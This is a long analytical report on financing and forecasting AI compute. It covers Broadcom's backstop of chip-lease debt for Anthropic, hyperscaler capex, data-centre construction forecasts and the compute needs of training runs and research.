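The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes. On $24 billion, that saves about $660 million a year while the whole amount is outstanding. Broadcom covers A2 lenders' losses, but the SPV also repays them before B lenders, and they would have accepted a somewhat lower rate for that alone. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper bound on what Broadcom's backing is worth to investors.

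I'd be reasonable to doubt that the bound is strict.

The gap in rates may understate the value of Broadcom's backing. The B rate may already be lower because of Broadcom's promise, since B lenders would presumably keep getting paid if Broadcom took over the lease. The SPV also had to sell only $4.5 billion of unbacked notes. Selling all $34.5 billion without support would probably have required a rate above 8.5%, if it was possible at all.

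The gap also gives a rough idea of how risky lenders thought Anthropic was. Suppose B lenders expected to lose everything in a default and wanted only the same average return as A2 lenders. An extra 2.75% a year would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.75% a year, or 13% over five years. If they expected to recover half their money, the five-year risk would be about 25%. Their real estimate was probably lower, because lenders also want a reward for taking risk.

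A strong company's backing doesn't always make debt cheap. Lake Mariner pays 7.75% interest despite Google's support. Epoch AI attributes the rate to possible construction delays and the limits on what Google has promised.

### If Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic defaulted on the chip lease when the SPV still owed $21 billion on the A notes and $4 billion on the B notes, Broadcom could take over the lease, pay the rent and find another use for the racks, or it could have the racks sold. Broadcom's quarterly report lists both options among its remedies. The money from a sale would go to the A lenders first and then to the B lenders. Broadcom would pay whatever the A lenders were still owed, up to $29 billion.

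| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $22 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $3 billion |
| $15 billion | $6 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |
| $8 billion | $13 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |

The SPV's owners would lose their equity in all four cases. The A lenders would lose money only if Broadcom couldn't pay either.

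The lower prices are more realistic, because Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak and few companies wanted more chips. Google would be the obvious buyer, since the racks hold its own TPUs.

If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack would probably soon miss its rent. At Lake Mariner, Google could then pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The support starts only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to finish the buildings.

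This arrangement makes some sense because Google could end up with working data centres full of chips it knows how to use, which would be worth more to Google than to almost anyone else. But in a severe slump, Google might have too much capacity of its own.

### Broadcom's growing exposure

Broadcom's operating cash flow was $10.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 3 May 2026, so the $29 billion maximum equals nearly nine months of cash flow at that rate. *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (Broadcom, 2026) describes Broadcom's later support for a second SPV, which will buy chips for Anthropic with deliveries starting in 2027. The support equals the first-lien debt, the debt that the SPV must repay first. If that debt is 87% of the $63 billion, the same share as in the first deal, Broadcom is backing another $55 billion.

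Broadcom's promise to accept up to $42 billion of notes as rent adds to this exposure. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach. The interest is added to the debt, so a $10 billion note at 9% would grow to about $10.9 billion in a year.

Together, the three promises could reach about $126 billion, or three years of Broadcom's operating cash flow at its spring rate. They probably won't all peak at once, because Broadcom's exposure on a chip lease shrinks as Anthropic pays the rent. Broadcom also expects its AI chip revenue to grow from about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. But Anthropic is likely to be its largest customer for computing chips in 2027, so a default would cut Broadcom's income just as lenders asked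 it to pay.

The notes might not help Anthropic in a crisis either, because some defaults would make much of its rent due immediately and also limit its use of the notes to pay that rent.

### Nvidia and circular deals

Nvidia supported its customers in similar ways before Broadcom did. The best-known example is Nvidia's non-binding plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The Information calls Broadcom's version "a bigger gamble" because Broadcom has less money to fall back on.

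Critics call such deals circular because the supplier gets its own money back as revenue. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on Nvidia systems. At a 75% gross margin, those systems cost Nvidia about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and owns $10 billion of shares, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the lab fails, the shares become worthless, but Nvidia's net cash loss is only about $2.5 billion.

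During a shortage, the true cost is higher, because another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same systems. Circular deals probably added little to Nvidia's total sales in 2026, because it could sell nearly everything it made anyway. They would distort sales much more once supply caught up with demand.

Broadcom's deals with Anthropic are less circular than this example. Most of the cash comes from outside lenders, and Broadcom pays only after a default. Anthropic's customers also paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so its demand for chips doesn't depend only on its suppliers' money.

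The stronger objection is that the same few companies would take losses in several ways at once. Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic, has invested in the company and backs Fluidstack's rent. Rijo reports that Google can also make a further $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. If Anthropic missed them, it could lose that funding when it most needed money for rent. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

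Customers can provide a backstop too. Under their contract, Meta has promised to buy any GPUs that Nebius can't sell, which lets Nebius borrow on the strength of Meta's credit, according to a sponsored article in The Information. Meta has no chip sales to protect, and it can probably use the GPUs itself.

### Hyperscalers' spending and cash flow

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put capital expenditure (capex) at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. Their combined free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, was $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

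Epoch AI had found that capex at these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew 23%, based on company accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Planned 2026 capex (company guidance, October) | When capex would pass operating cash flow (Epoch AI's trend) | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
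|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Around mid-2026 | Negative |
| Google | $195 billion to $205 billion | Early 2027 | Negative |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

Free cash flow at Google and Meta turned negative earlier than the trend implied, though one quarter can mislead. Google's minus $9.1 billion also reflected a European Commission fine and a stock of parts for TPU systems the company planned to sell.

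These companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because they pay for a server at once but spread its cost over several years in their profit figures. They do need to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep raising capex.

By a rough calculation, hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex) could exceed their operating cash flow by about $145 billion in 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives capex of $777 billion for 2026 and a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a research firm's projection that capex will nearly equal operating cash flow that year. If operating cash flow is also about $777 billion in 2026 and grows 23%, it will reach $956 billion in 2027, which leaves the $145 billion gap. If capex grew 70% with the same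 growth in cash flow, the gap would be about $365 billion.

The smaller gap looks manageable. Alphabet, Google's parent, had already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that by late October Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, with a $60 billion plan behind it. A gap of $365 billion a year would be much harder to finance, especially if it kept growing.

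Capex also leaves out many of the hyperscalers' obligations. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which leaves about $33 billion for other investors to provide. Meta will rent the data centres once they open. PIMCO, a bond investor, counts $822 billion of future lease payments that don't yet appear on hyperscalers' balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

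### Whether money limits growth

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's project that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI adds that much of the financing was arranged before that revenue jumped in 2026, which would make it a good test of lenders' willingness to lend on the expectation of growth.

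The dates make this case weaker evidence about labs with little revenue than it first appears. Broadcom's agreement with the investors is dated 8 June, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion. The chip debt is about 70% of the total, so most of the lenders made their final commitment to a much larger company, though they may have agreed on the main terms earlier.

Later events support the conclusion itself. The $63 billion deal came less than five months after the first and was almost twice as large. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity, so it had money it couldn't spend on time. Oracle's New Mexico campus lacked a pipeline and an air permit.

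People who call capital the bottleneck often have a commercial interest in saying so. The sponsored article in The Information makes this claim in its headline, but the neocloud executives it quotes are less convinced. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would always finance contracts with customers whose credit is strong. Lambda's Charles Fisher called the difficulty more a matter of "choreography", because customers want capacity long before a building is ready. In June, Broadcom executive Won Kim said demand was growing faster than traditional capital markets could handle, according to TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion*. But in October, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the $63 billion deal proved that capital was available.

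Money is a more immediate problem for neoclouds. CoreWeave paid $846 million of interest in the third quarter, equal to 23% of its revenue, and its free cash flow was about negative $7.5 billion. Customers helped by paying $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Power is still the main bottleneck even for neoclouds, in the newsletter's view.

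It is unclear whether Broadcom's structure can grow as planned. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 GW through 2028. If each gigawatt needed $30 billion of backed debt, the maximum per gigawatt in the first deal, Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion, less whatever Anthropic and other labs had repaid by then. The full $600 billion equals about 14 years of Broadcom's operating cash flow at its spring 2026 rate. To reach that scale, either lenders would have to accept much more unbacked debt, or richer companies such as Google would have to share the risk.

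Lenders can also change their minds much faster than anyone can build a fab or a grid connection. Their willingness to lend depends on the labs' revenue, so a few disappointing quarters could raise interest rates for every project at once. Projects with committed loans could probably continue, but neoclouds and developers that still needed to borrow would have to delay or cancel theirs.

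## Forecasting supply from trends, components and construction sites

Common extrapolations of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2027 range from about 100 million to about 220 million H100e, although the lowest and highest both start from the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Two ways to check these forecasts are to forecast the supply of chip components and to count the buildings that will house the chips.

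### Extending the trend

The simplest method assumes that the stock of chips keeps multiplying by the same factor each year:

stock after n years = stock today × gⁿ

If g is 3.3, the 20 million grows to 66 million by the end of 2026 and 218 million by the end of 2027. If g is 2.25, it grows to 45 million and 101 million by the same dates.

The higher rate comes from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which fitted an exponential curve to the H100e sold in each quarter since 2022. The fit gave growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That interval alone gives a 2027 stock of between 146 million and 336 million H100e.

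Epoch AI describes its figure of 3.3 as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the curve to quarterly sales. Its newer figure of 2.5 also describes quarterly sales, so the main difference is that the 3.3 curve starts in 2022, before the 2023 surge, and the 2.5 curve starts in 2024.

Since both rates describe sales, it is safer to extend sales and add them to the stock. Designers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, so:

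stock at end of 2027 = 20 million + 13 million × (g + g²)

Here g is the factor by which sales grow each year. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated g another way. AI spending was growing about 70% a year, and each dollar bought about 30% more computing each year, so g was about 1.7 × 1.3, or 2.2.

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3 times a year | 66 million H100e | 218 million H100e |
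| Sales grow 2.5 times a year | 53 million | 134 million |
| Sales grow 2.2 times a year | 49 million | 112 million |
| Stock grows 2.25 times a year | 45 million | 101 million |

The top row is hard to believe because it requires sales of about 152 million H100e in 2027 alone, nearly 12 times as many as in 2025. Those chips would need more than 120 GW at Stargate Abilene's ratio of about 810 watts of IT load per H100e, or about 90 GW if newer chips cut the ratio by a quarter. The most optimistic construction forecast for 2027 is about 50 GW. Recent growth is also slower. Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year.

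All four rows count chips sold. If installation takes one or two quarters, only 84 million to 106 million of the 134 million in the second row would be running at the end of 2027.

A trend also contains no information about what produces it. A forecaster can't tell from it that memory makers have run out of cleanroom space, or that Nvidia has just found more of some component. Extrapolating the trend works well as long as the causes of past growth persist, and the forecaster needs other evidence to judge whether they will.

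### Multiplying chip output by chip improvement

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, did look elsewhere. The forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, but its estimate of chip production doesn't depend on the scenario. Dean split growth into two factors:

growth in computing = growth in chip output × growth in performance per unit of chip area

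Dean put the first factor at 1.65 and the second at 1.35, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. At that rate, the world's stock would rise from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.

The 1.35 figure is Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. An H100 performs about 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, and Dean expected Rubin to perform 6 quadrillion. Rubin uses about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of area would grow 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

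To forecast chip output, Dean looked for the component that would limit production. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year, and SK Hynix expected similar growth in demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both had expanded much faster in 2024, so Dean assumed that raw capacity would double each year. But newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, so Dean divided that factor of two by 1.2, which gives annual growth in output by a factor of roughly 1.65.

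Dean thought logic wafers were "very unlikely" to limit production before 2028. AI accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023, and the lines had sometimes run at only 70% of capacity. Dean calculated that even if AI's use of these wafers doubled every year, it would take no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. After that, wafer supply would slow the growth in chip output to around 25% a year.

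The main advantage of this method is that a reader can see which assumption failed, but each factor has its own error, and the errors multiply. If Dean had used factors of 1.8 and 1.5, neither of which would have looked absurd in 2025, growth would have been 2.7 times a year and the projected stock for December 2027 would have been about 150 million.

### The AI 2027 forecast after twenty months

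The forecast has been close on the total, somewhat less close on growth and far off on logic wafers. The right-hand column of this table uses Epoch AI's sales data and the extrapolations above, except for power.

| | Dean's figure, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100e made or sold in 2024 | 5 million | About 5 million |
| H100e made or sold in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
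| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 7 million |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 million | 49 million to 53 million (extrapolated) |
| Power needed at end of 2025 | 15 GW | 20 GW to 30 GW |

Dean's forecast of the stock at the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled. Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI's data show, then expected it to grow by a factor of 2.1 during 2025, when it grew by a factor of about 2.9. Starting from the 7 million in Epoch AI's data, a growth factor of 2.25 would have given 16 million and a factor of 3.3 would have given 23 million. The actual stock was almost exactly midway between those two figures.

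Some of the difference in starting points comes from gaps in Epoch AI's series rather than from a mistake by Dean. The series begins in 2022 and includes only Nvidia and Google until 2024, so it leaves out older chips and smaller designers. It shows Nvidia selling about 1.1 million H100e in 2023, close to Dean's 1.2 million. Dean assumed another 0.8 million from everyone else, mostly Google, but Epoch AI has since put Google's share at only about 0.2 million.

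The forecast of a stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 will probably be too low as well. It implies that designers will sell only 20 million during the year, about one and a half times as many as in 2025. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million in one quarter, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was more than double that of a year earlier.

Logic wafers were among the scarcest components in 2026. Dean's mistake was to treat the N3 and N5 processes as one pool. His estimate of AI's share was reasonable, since AI may have used about 30% of N3 and N5 wafers combined that year. But AI designs moved to N3 all at once, and a designer whose chip needs N3 has little use for spare N5 capacity. A forecast that separated the processes might have predicted the shortage.

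Dean's weakest estimate is for power. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e for 2025, including the rest of the data centre, but OpenAI's disclosed power implies about 1,100 watts. Plans for power stations based on the forecast would therefore have fallen short, even though its chip count was nearly right.

*Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario about Europe's place in AI, extends this method to 2031. In this forecast, capacity grows from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW, while yearly growth slows from about 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mostly because there are too few extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip.

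Europe 2031 also gives an upper bound. It assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 GW to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. The project describes its forecast as well within that limit, but the extra 340 GW or so would take about 40% of the machines' potential output, leaving the rest for phones, PCs and other uses. That is possible, since AI chips are already displacing phone chips, but it isn't a conservative assumption.

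### Counting construction sites

A data centre that will open in late 2027 usually exists already, as a building site, a permit or an order for transformers. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 facilities through permits, property records, power use, public-records requests and satellite images, and forecasts the IT load of each one through 2032. The method has four steps:

1. List the sites and their planned capacity.
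2. Judge from images and filings how far each has got.
3. Estimate when each phase will open, based on how long similar buildings took.
4. Add up the phases that should open in a given year.

In October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used this model to forecast about 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, roughly as much as all the world's data centres had at the end of 2024. Their strongest evidence is 40 campuses that together are due to add more than 24 GW that year. Most of these are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Several hundred other sites are also at an advanced stage.

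Two further indicators cover projects at an earlier stage. Hyperscalers were starting construction on more capacity each quarter than ever before, mainly because of two companies that the group doesn't name. The other indicator is the nearly $1 trillion of binding leases. Construction starts are the better evidence for 2027, because a lease shows that a tenant has agreed to pay but is less informative about when the building will open.

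The forecast requires the 40 campuses to add about 600 MW each in 2027. If Epoch AI's dates are right, Abilene, one of the best-known projects in the world, added roughly that much during 2026, going from 206 MW to 824 MW of IT load. The forecast no longer seems far-fetched, but it leaves little room for the faults and late deliveries that even experienced builders report.

SemiAnalysis sells the site data behind the forecast to hyperscalers, chip companies and investors, so outsiders can't remove sites they doubt and recalculate the total. Epoch AI's public site database covers less than half of global AI compute, so outsiders can use it to confirm some of the largest projects but not the total.

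### Twenty-five gigawatts or fifty

In the autumn, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter showed SemiAnalysis's data on the *All-In* podcast, cited its forecast as 43 GW and called it too aggressive. He expected about 25 GW, which he described as a hunch. The published forecast is 50 GW, about a sixth higher than the figure he cited.

Morgan Stanley's forecast lies between the two. The bank expects hyperscalers and neoclouds to add 32 GW in 2027, 48% more than in 2026, and 39 GW in 2028, according to TMTPost's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for about 85% of the additions. The forecast leaves out some builders that SemiAnalysis counts, so the bank's real disagreement with SemiAnalysis is probably smaller than 18 GW.

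Ordinary delays can't easily reduce 50 GW to 25 GW. Suppose the world was due to add 25 GW in 2026 and 50 GW in 2027, spread evenly through each year, and every site opened six months late. About 38 GW would then arrive in 2027, made up of half of each year's planned capacity. The 2027 total would fall to 25 GW only if every site were a full year late. Some projects, such as Oracle's in New Mexico, are much later than that, but advanced sites have more often slipped by a few months.

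A better argument for a number below 50 GW is that most of the 60 GW SemiAnalysis counted under construction in October would have to open during 2027 to reach 50. If sites take two years to build and developers start them at a steady pace, half of the capacity under construction at any time opens within the next 12 months, which here is 30 GW. If they take 18 months, two-thirds opens, or 40 GW. Record construction starts lower both estimates, because an unusually large share of the 60 GW is then at an early stage. SemiAnalysis knows the stage of each site, so its forecast should be more accurate than these estimates. Still, 50 GW requires either very fast building or many sites near completion.

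Chip supply gives an independent estimate. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and installation takes one or two quarters, between 51 million and 65 million H100 equivalents will enter service in 2027. The power they need depends on the chips' efficiency.

| IT load per H100e | Power for the new chips | H100e that 25 GW could hold | H100e that 50 GW could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 watts (Abilene) | 42 GW to 52 GW | 31 million | 62 million |
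| 600 watts (about a quarter less) | 31 GW to 39 GW | 42 million | 83 million |

At Abilene's ratio, the chip trend matches SemiAnalysis's forecast almost exactly. With more efficient chips, it is closer to Morgan Stanley's. Gerstner's 25 GW fits neither row and would leave at least 9 million H100e without data center space, unless operators removed that many old chips to make room. On this evidence, a figure in the 30s or 40s of gigawatts is more likely than 25 GW or 50 GW.

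A few companies could still change the total substantially. SemiAnalysis argues that SpaceX can reach more than 10 GW by the end of 2027, although its largest site, Colossus 2, drew perhaps 1.2 GW in November 2026. A shortfall at SpaceX alone would lower the world total by several gigawatts. The same analysis reports that Microsoft has contracted more than 10 GW, after pausing much of its leasing in late 2024. A forecast that assumed the pause would continue would have badly underestimated Microsoft's contracted capacity.

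Growth in later years depends more on power. In June SemiAnalysis forecast that yearly additions in the United States would rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, an average increase of about 41% a year. It expects on-site generators to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, because the grid isn't growing fast enough. Few of those data centres have permits yet, so the 2030 figure is much closer to a trend extrapolation than to a count of construction sites.

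### If chips and buildings get out of step

Building and chip forecasts can disagree even when both are accurate. A developer may count a building once its power and cooling work, while a chip designer counts a GPU on delivery to a server maker. Between those events, someone has to match the GPUs with a building. Some new buildings will also hold ordinary servers, which need power but add no H100e.

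The mismatch would look quite different in each direction, and different again if the real problem were weak demand.

| What to look at | Too few buildings | Too few chips | Too few customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for working GPUs | High | High | Falling |
| Rent for powered, empty space | High | Falling | Falling |
| Chip stocks | Rising at cloud companies and server makers | Low | Rising, as buyers postpone deliveries |
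| Finished sites | Fill up quickly | Stand with their cooling switched off | Open late or run below capacity |

Some chips seem to have been unavailable to rent in 2026 because data centres weren't ready for them. Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了* reports SemiAnalysis's view that GPUs were in slight surplus and easier to get than powered space, but that this could reverse by 2028 and leave too many data centres. The surplus was relative to the space ready for GPUs, so it could exist even while chip designers couldn't get enough wafers or memory.

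Zitron (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, went much further in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, inferring from $374 billion of construction in progress that more than $200 billion of GPUs were undeployed. Construction in progress is an accounting category for assets that a company has paid for but not yet put to use.

Some of that stock is normal, because chips take time to install. Nvidia's revenue over the two quarters that ended in July was about $178 billion, so an installation time of one or two quarters would leave roughly $90 billion to $180 billion of its products waiting at any time. Zitron's figure is slightly above that range. The figure depends on how much of the $374 billion is chips, since construction in progress includes half-built halls, transformers and cooling equipment. It would be more alarming if it kept rising after Nvidia's sales levelled off, because normal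 installation time could not then explain the increase.

A company's decision to start renting out its own capacity is an even more ambiguous sign. *SemiAnalysis驳斥“算力过剩论* (龙, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 13% and Nebius's 15% in a day in July, on news that Meta planned to sell computing to others. Investors took the plan to mean that Meta had too much capacity. SemiAnalysis replied that Meta had signed for more than 5 GW in the first half of the year, had another 2.5 GW under construction at its two largest campuses, and would spend even more in 2027. SpaceX was then charging three to four times the usual price for short rentals, so Meta had a good reason to rent out chips even if it could have used them. The same decision after rents had fallen would be better evidence of a surplus.

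Leaving a building idle costs much less than leaving chips idle, which is why Anthropic Direct secures the building first. A lab that isn't sure how many chips it will get should therefore reserve somewhat more space than it expects to need. If every lab does this, some buildings will stand empty in 2028 even if demand for AI is strong.

Such a surplus could still hurt some landlords. At 22V Research's price, the rent on 10 GW left empty for a year would be about $20 billion. Tenants with binding leases would pay most of it, but developers who built without a tenant would receive no rent, and their lenders would probably suffer first. An early sign of this kind of surplus would be falling rents for empty space while GPU rents stayed firm. Another would be satellite images showing that the cooling fans on a finished building never run, which is hard to explain otherwise.

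### How other supply forecasts turned out

World totals have been easier to forecast than the capacity of single companies or sites. The first three rows compare Dean's forecast with Epoch AI's later estimates of the outcome. The others compare developers' promises with the dates that Knuhtsen and colleagues established.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5 million H100e | About 0.6 million | About 2.4 times too high |
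| Meta's chips, end of 2025 | 2.7 million H100e | About 2.3 million | 17% too high |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 4.0 million H100e | About 5 million | 20% too low |
| Nebius in New Jersey, first 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | 3 months late |
| Nebius in New Jersey, first 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months late |

Dean's figure for xAI relied on the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. The forecast for Google, by contrast, was too low, and such errors partly cancel in the global total. Chips that one buyer can't pay for or house usually go to another, so the total depends mostly on how many chips the factories make. But a customer waiting for a delayed building has no substitute for it.

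Most of the error comes from timing, even when a forecaster watches the site closely. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. Its November estimate implies about that capacity, so the projected size was right, but the site may have reached it up to four months late. Epoch AI also moved two of Abilene's buildings to later dates in its timeline.

SemiAnalysis has had some clear successes. Before CoreWeave reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis told clients that Core Scientific's Denton campus, where CoreWeave is the tenant, would be late. Knuhtsen and colleagues also claim success for predicting that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026. That prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance, but they wrote in June, with six months left in the year, so it had not yet been tested against the actual result.

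None of these results tests a forecast of world construction more than a year ahead, such as the 50 GW figure. SemiAnalysis's 2026 forecast barely changed in the six months to June, but by then most of the buildings were well under way. The 40 campuses offer the earliest test for 2027. Abilene's third and fourth buildings needed another seven or eight months after they looked half finished, so a campus that had its cooling equipment in October 2026 should be running by summer 2027. If much of the 24 GW is still not running that July, the full 50 GW will no longer be achievable.

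## Forecasting the need for training and inference computing

OpenAI plans to have 30 GW of computing capacity by 2030, and Anthropic's deals suggest it will have about as much. Together they would have roughly 18 times the 3.3 GW they had at the end of 2025. Forecasters can estimate the need for training fairly directly from the size of past runs. The need for inference is much harder to estimate, because different plausible assumptions about users and models can change the result tenfold.

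### The size of a training run

The amount of calculation in a training run is:

calculation = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

An H100 can do about 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take just under five months to do 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about that many operations, the most of any training run that Epoch AI lists.

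The computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The trend is less certain after early 2025, because the labs have disclosed little about their newest models. GPT-5 also appears to be an exception. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing for its final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though the company's R&D compute budget was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

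Power grows more slowly than calculation, because chips become more efficient and longer runs spread the work over more time:

growth in power = growth in calculation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If training compute grows 4.5 times a year while efficiency and the length of training runs each grow 1.4 times, the power needed grows about 2.3 times a year, close to the 2.2 times that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI expects run length to grow only 10% to 20% a year in future. At 15%, the same formula gives power growth of 2.8 times a year.

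*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, uses annual growth factors of 2.2 to 2.9 for the power demand of the largest training runs. S&P Global reported that these runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025, so they would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The fourfold range for 2030 comes from a modest difference in annual growth, compounded over about four and a half years.

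### Limits on length, money and sites

A longer run gives the chips more time, but to finish on the same date it has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. A simple model of this trade-off is:

effective training = T × e⁻ᵍᵀ

A training run gives the best result when its length in years is 1/g, where g is the rate at which chips and methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold each year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4. The best length is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 months.

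On the current trend, frontier training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and labs added chips no faster than before, growth in training compute would slow from five times a year to about 3.6.

Money is probably a tighter limit. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year. OpenAI's final training runs cost around $500 million in 2024, so at that rate they would cost $21 billion in 2027, $75 billion in 2028 and more than $900 billion in 2030. That 2030 figure is more than OpenAI expects to spend on all its compute through 2030. Cost growth therefore has to slow before then, unless OpenAI's budget grows far beyond its plan.

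The power available at a single site is a looser limit on training runs. In an earlier study, Epoch AI judged that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW would probably be possible by 2030, enough for runs of up to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from the level of Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest runs would pass that size around mid-2029. Labs could run larger ones by splitting them between campuses, as Google DeepMind has already done, but the links between sites would need enormous bandwidth.

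### Why research uses more than the final run

A forecast based only on the biggest training run misses most of a lab's R&D compute. Before the final run, researchers test ideas at several sizes, generate synthetic training data and train models that the lab never releases. If a lab tries 200 ideas, each with 1% of the final run's compute, the experiments together use twice as much as the final run.

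The best evidence comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). It compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
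| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a run by dividing its number of operations by the chips' effective speed, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, and costs about $250 million at $2.25 per chip-hour. Within the ranges they considered likely for pre-training, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million, so the shares in the table are rough.

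The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail and need debugging, than during final training runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and much of MiniMax's final-run spending may have gone to a single video model.

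In a 2025 forecast for AI 2027, Dean assumed a very different split, with 40% of the leading lab's computing going to training runs in 2024 and only 4% to experiments. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending that year. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because Dean could have counted large runs for models that OpenAI never released.

A lab's computing needs in 2030 depend heavily on what share of its R&D computing goes to final training runs. Training one model at 4 GW for 8.6 months uses about 2.9 gigawatt-years. If final runs were still a tenth of the lab's R&D computing, it would need 29 GW for R&D alone, almost all of OpenAI's target. If they were a fifth, it would need about 14 GW and could use the rest for customers. A 4 GW run is therefore compatible with OpenAI's plan only if final runs take a larger share of R&D than in 2024.

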